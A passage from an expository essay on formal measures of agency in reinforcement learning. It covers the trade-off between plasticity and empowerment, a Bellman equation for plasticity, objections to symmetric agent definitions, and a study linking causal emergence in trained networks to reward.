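Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent can't maximise plasticity and empowerment at the same time. If an agent has two options at each step, for example, each action carries at most 1 bit of information. Any part of that information determined by earlier observations counts toward plasticity, and only the rest can count toward empowerment.

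The conflict therefore results partly from how the measures work. The agent that checks the wiring and always lights the lamp has 1 bit of plasticity and no effective empowerment, but responding to the wiring has not reduced its control in the ordinary sense.

A more substantial conflict arises on the environment's side. In a summary of the paper, Abel and colleagues explain that an agent in full control of its world can't also be surprised by it. This is a problem only near the limit. An agent well below it can increase both quantities, and an agent can also alternate between trying things out and responding to the results.

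### A mouse among levers and lights

Abel and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered 0 to n. Each room has a lever and a light, and the mouse sees only the light in its own room. In room i, the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin flip does.

To put numbers on this, let there be five rooms and let each lever have two positions, "on" and "off". Each room is then a version of the lamp with k = i/n. We can compare a mouse that sets the lever at random with one that copies the light's last state, each staying in one room:

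| Room | Chance that the lever controls the light | Empowerment of the random mouse, per step | Plasticity of the copying mouse, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 25% | 0.046 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 0.189 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 3 | 75% | 0.456 bits | 0.544 bits |
| 4 | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The random mouse has no plasticity and the copying mouse has no effective empowerment. The random mouse's effective empowerment and the copying mouse's plasticity are the most that any mouse could achieve in the same room over a long run, and they add up to 1 bit in every row. In room 4, the copying mouse has nothing to respond to because the light never changes unless the mouse changes it.

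Abel and colleagues then let the coin's bias drift over time. A mouse that always stays in the last room has full control but never learns of the drift. In room 0, the mouse can learn as much as possible about the coin but can't affect the light.

### What happens when an agent seeks plasticity?

The copying mouse's bits in room 0 are responses to coin tosses, which suggests that plasticity may be a poor thing to maximise by itself. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, provide a way to test this. A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Theirs is

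V(s,a) = max_π E[ log( π(a'|s,a,s') / q(a'|s,a) ) + γV(s',a') ],

where s' is the next state, a' is the agent's response to it, and q is the average of the policy π over all the states that might have come next. If only one next state is possible, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0. If two are equally likely and the agent has a different response to each, the ratio is 2 and the reward is 1 bit.

Lucas and Precup prove that repeatedly applying the equation leads to a single solution, and that there is always an optimal deterministic policy, which has no effective empowerment.

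They tested the method in three small environments. In a grid with two rooms, every action in one room sent the agent to a random square, while the agent could move normally in the other. Maximising plasticity led the agent to the random room, where there was the most noise to respond to, although responding achieved nothing.

Another environment had only two states. In state 1 the agent's action determines the next state, and in state 0 it has no effect. The learned policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The plasticity value may be too high under Abel and colleagues' definition. If a fair coin determines which state follows state 0, an agent that always leaves state 1 immediately spends two thirds of its time in state 0. The next state is unpredictable only from state 0, so the agent's plasticity is at most 0.67 bits per step. The reported 0.92 matches the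 information that the current state alone gives about the current action, without accounting for what earlier actions already reveal. Lucas and Precup acknowledge a discrepancy between their equation and the original definition.

### Are both quantities enough to make an agent?

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Under this definition, an agent must both be affected by its environment and be able to affect it. One advantage is that applying the definition requires no judgement about goals.

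However, the mirror result implies that the environment passes the test whenever the agent does. This is reasonable in poker, because Alice's environment is Bob. But if a mouse sometimes copies a light and sometimes sets the lever at random, and the light is also partly random, then the light counts as an agent too. Abel and colleagues accept the symmetry and leave a full analysis of the proposal to later work. According to Hadi, Abel said in his talk that the two quantities capture only part of agency and leave out goals, intentions and internal models.

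That reply would allow the test to be necessary without being sufficient, but even this is doubtful. In a deterministic environment, the agent's actions fully determine its observations, so the observations add nothing and every agent has zero plasticity. A program that learns its way through a fixed maze would then not be an agent. Abel and colleagues give two replies:

- The environment couldn't have turned out differently, so there was nothing for the agent to adapt to.
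- An agent with limited memory may forget what it has seen, so the environment can look random from its point of view. A measure based on the agent's memory or beliefs could then be positive.

The first reply doesn't account for agents that don't know which deterministic environment they are in, such as the one that checks a lamp's wiring before using the switch. The lamp is deterministic with either wiring, so the agent's plasticity is 0 in both cases and the maximum over the two is also 0, even though the agent adapts. Getting the correct value of 1 bit requires adding a third environment in which a coin flip determines the wiring.

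The test also depends on the boundary. Let the robot with the faulty motor follow a random signal that points left or right, and let it observe where it ends up:

| Where the motor belongs | Plasticity | Effective empowerment | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |
| The robot | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits | Yes |

The signal fully determines the robot's actions if the motor is treated as part of the world, but if the motor is treated as part of the robot, its faults make the actions partly unpredictable, and the measure counts this as influence. The robot therefore qualifies as an agent only when the faulty motor is included in it. Using potential empowerment would remove this problem, since it is above zero in both rows, but very simple devices would then pass the test. For example, a doorbell responds to visitors, and its ringing can affect whether they press the button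 again.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, raise a similar objection to models that represent the agent and the environment as two Moore machines, which are systems that update an internal state and produce outputs from it. They argue that nothing in such a model distinguishes the agent from the environment, because both follow the same kind of rule. The objection applies equally to Abel and colleagues' framework, where swapping two labels turns the agent into the environment and the environment into the agent.

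Ohmura and colleagues look for the missing asymmetry inside the system. In their model, the body and the environment form one continuous physical process. A separate, higher-level law changes a feedback controller's target equations. Such an equation might require two operations to give the same result in either order. The two levels have different roles because the higher one sets the target and the lower one adjusts to meet it.

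This breaks the symmetry, but it still requires choosing a frame. A real system must store the current equation in some physical part, such as a memory chip, and an observer who includes that part in the lower level sees one physical process again. Kenton and colleagues' causal definition also breaks the symmetry, because it identifies the agent as the side that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The result of that test also depends on the chosen variables.

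### Looking inside a trained agent

Another approach is to ask how far the parts of a system work as a unit. Causal emergence measures how much information a whole system contains about its own future beyond what its parts contain separately. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) tested whether causal emergence is related to success in reinforcement learning.

They also had to choose a boundary. They chose a layer of 64 artificial neurons between the part of the network that processes the input and the part that chooses an action, because it was small enough to analyse, varied enough to be informative, and the same size in every task. To make the calculation manageable, they split the neurons into two groups and compared the groups with the whole.

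They trained agents in six environments, using two learning algorithms and two kinds of network in each, with ten runs per combination. At 21 points in each run, they stopped the learning and recorded ten test episodes, for a total of 50,400. They then calculated a score from −1 to 1 for how closely the overall change in causal emergence matched the direction associated with higher reward:

| Environment | Alignment with reward |
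|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | 1.00 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.49 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

The alignment was close to zero from one point to the next. The overall scores also didn't differ significantly from those of standard measures of the same neurons, such as entropy, so the scores are weak evidence that causal emergence has a special connection to reward.

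Causal emergence in the first 20% of training predicted the final reward better than any single standard measure in all six environments. The standard measures combined predicted it better than causal emergence did in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the combination improved the predictions in three environments and didn't make them worse in the other three.

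Treating the layer as a unit is therefore somewhat useful for prediction, mostly as a compact summary of what several other measures also capture. Despite its name, causal emergence is measured here from recorded activity rather than interventions, so a third factor could drive both it and the reward. Pigozzi and Levin acknowledge that their results don't establish causation. They plan to test whether directly changing an agent's causal emergence would change how well it learns.
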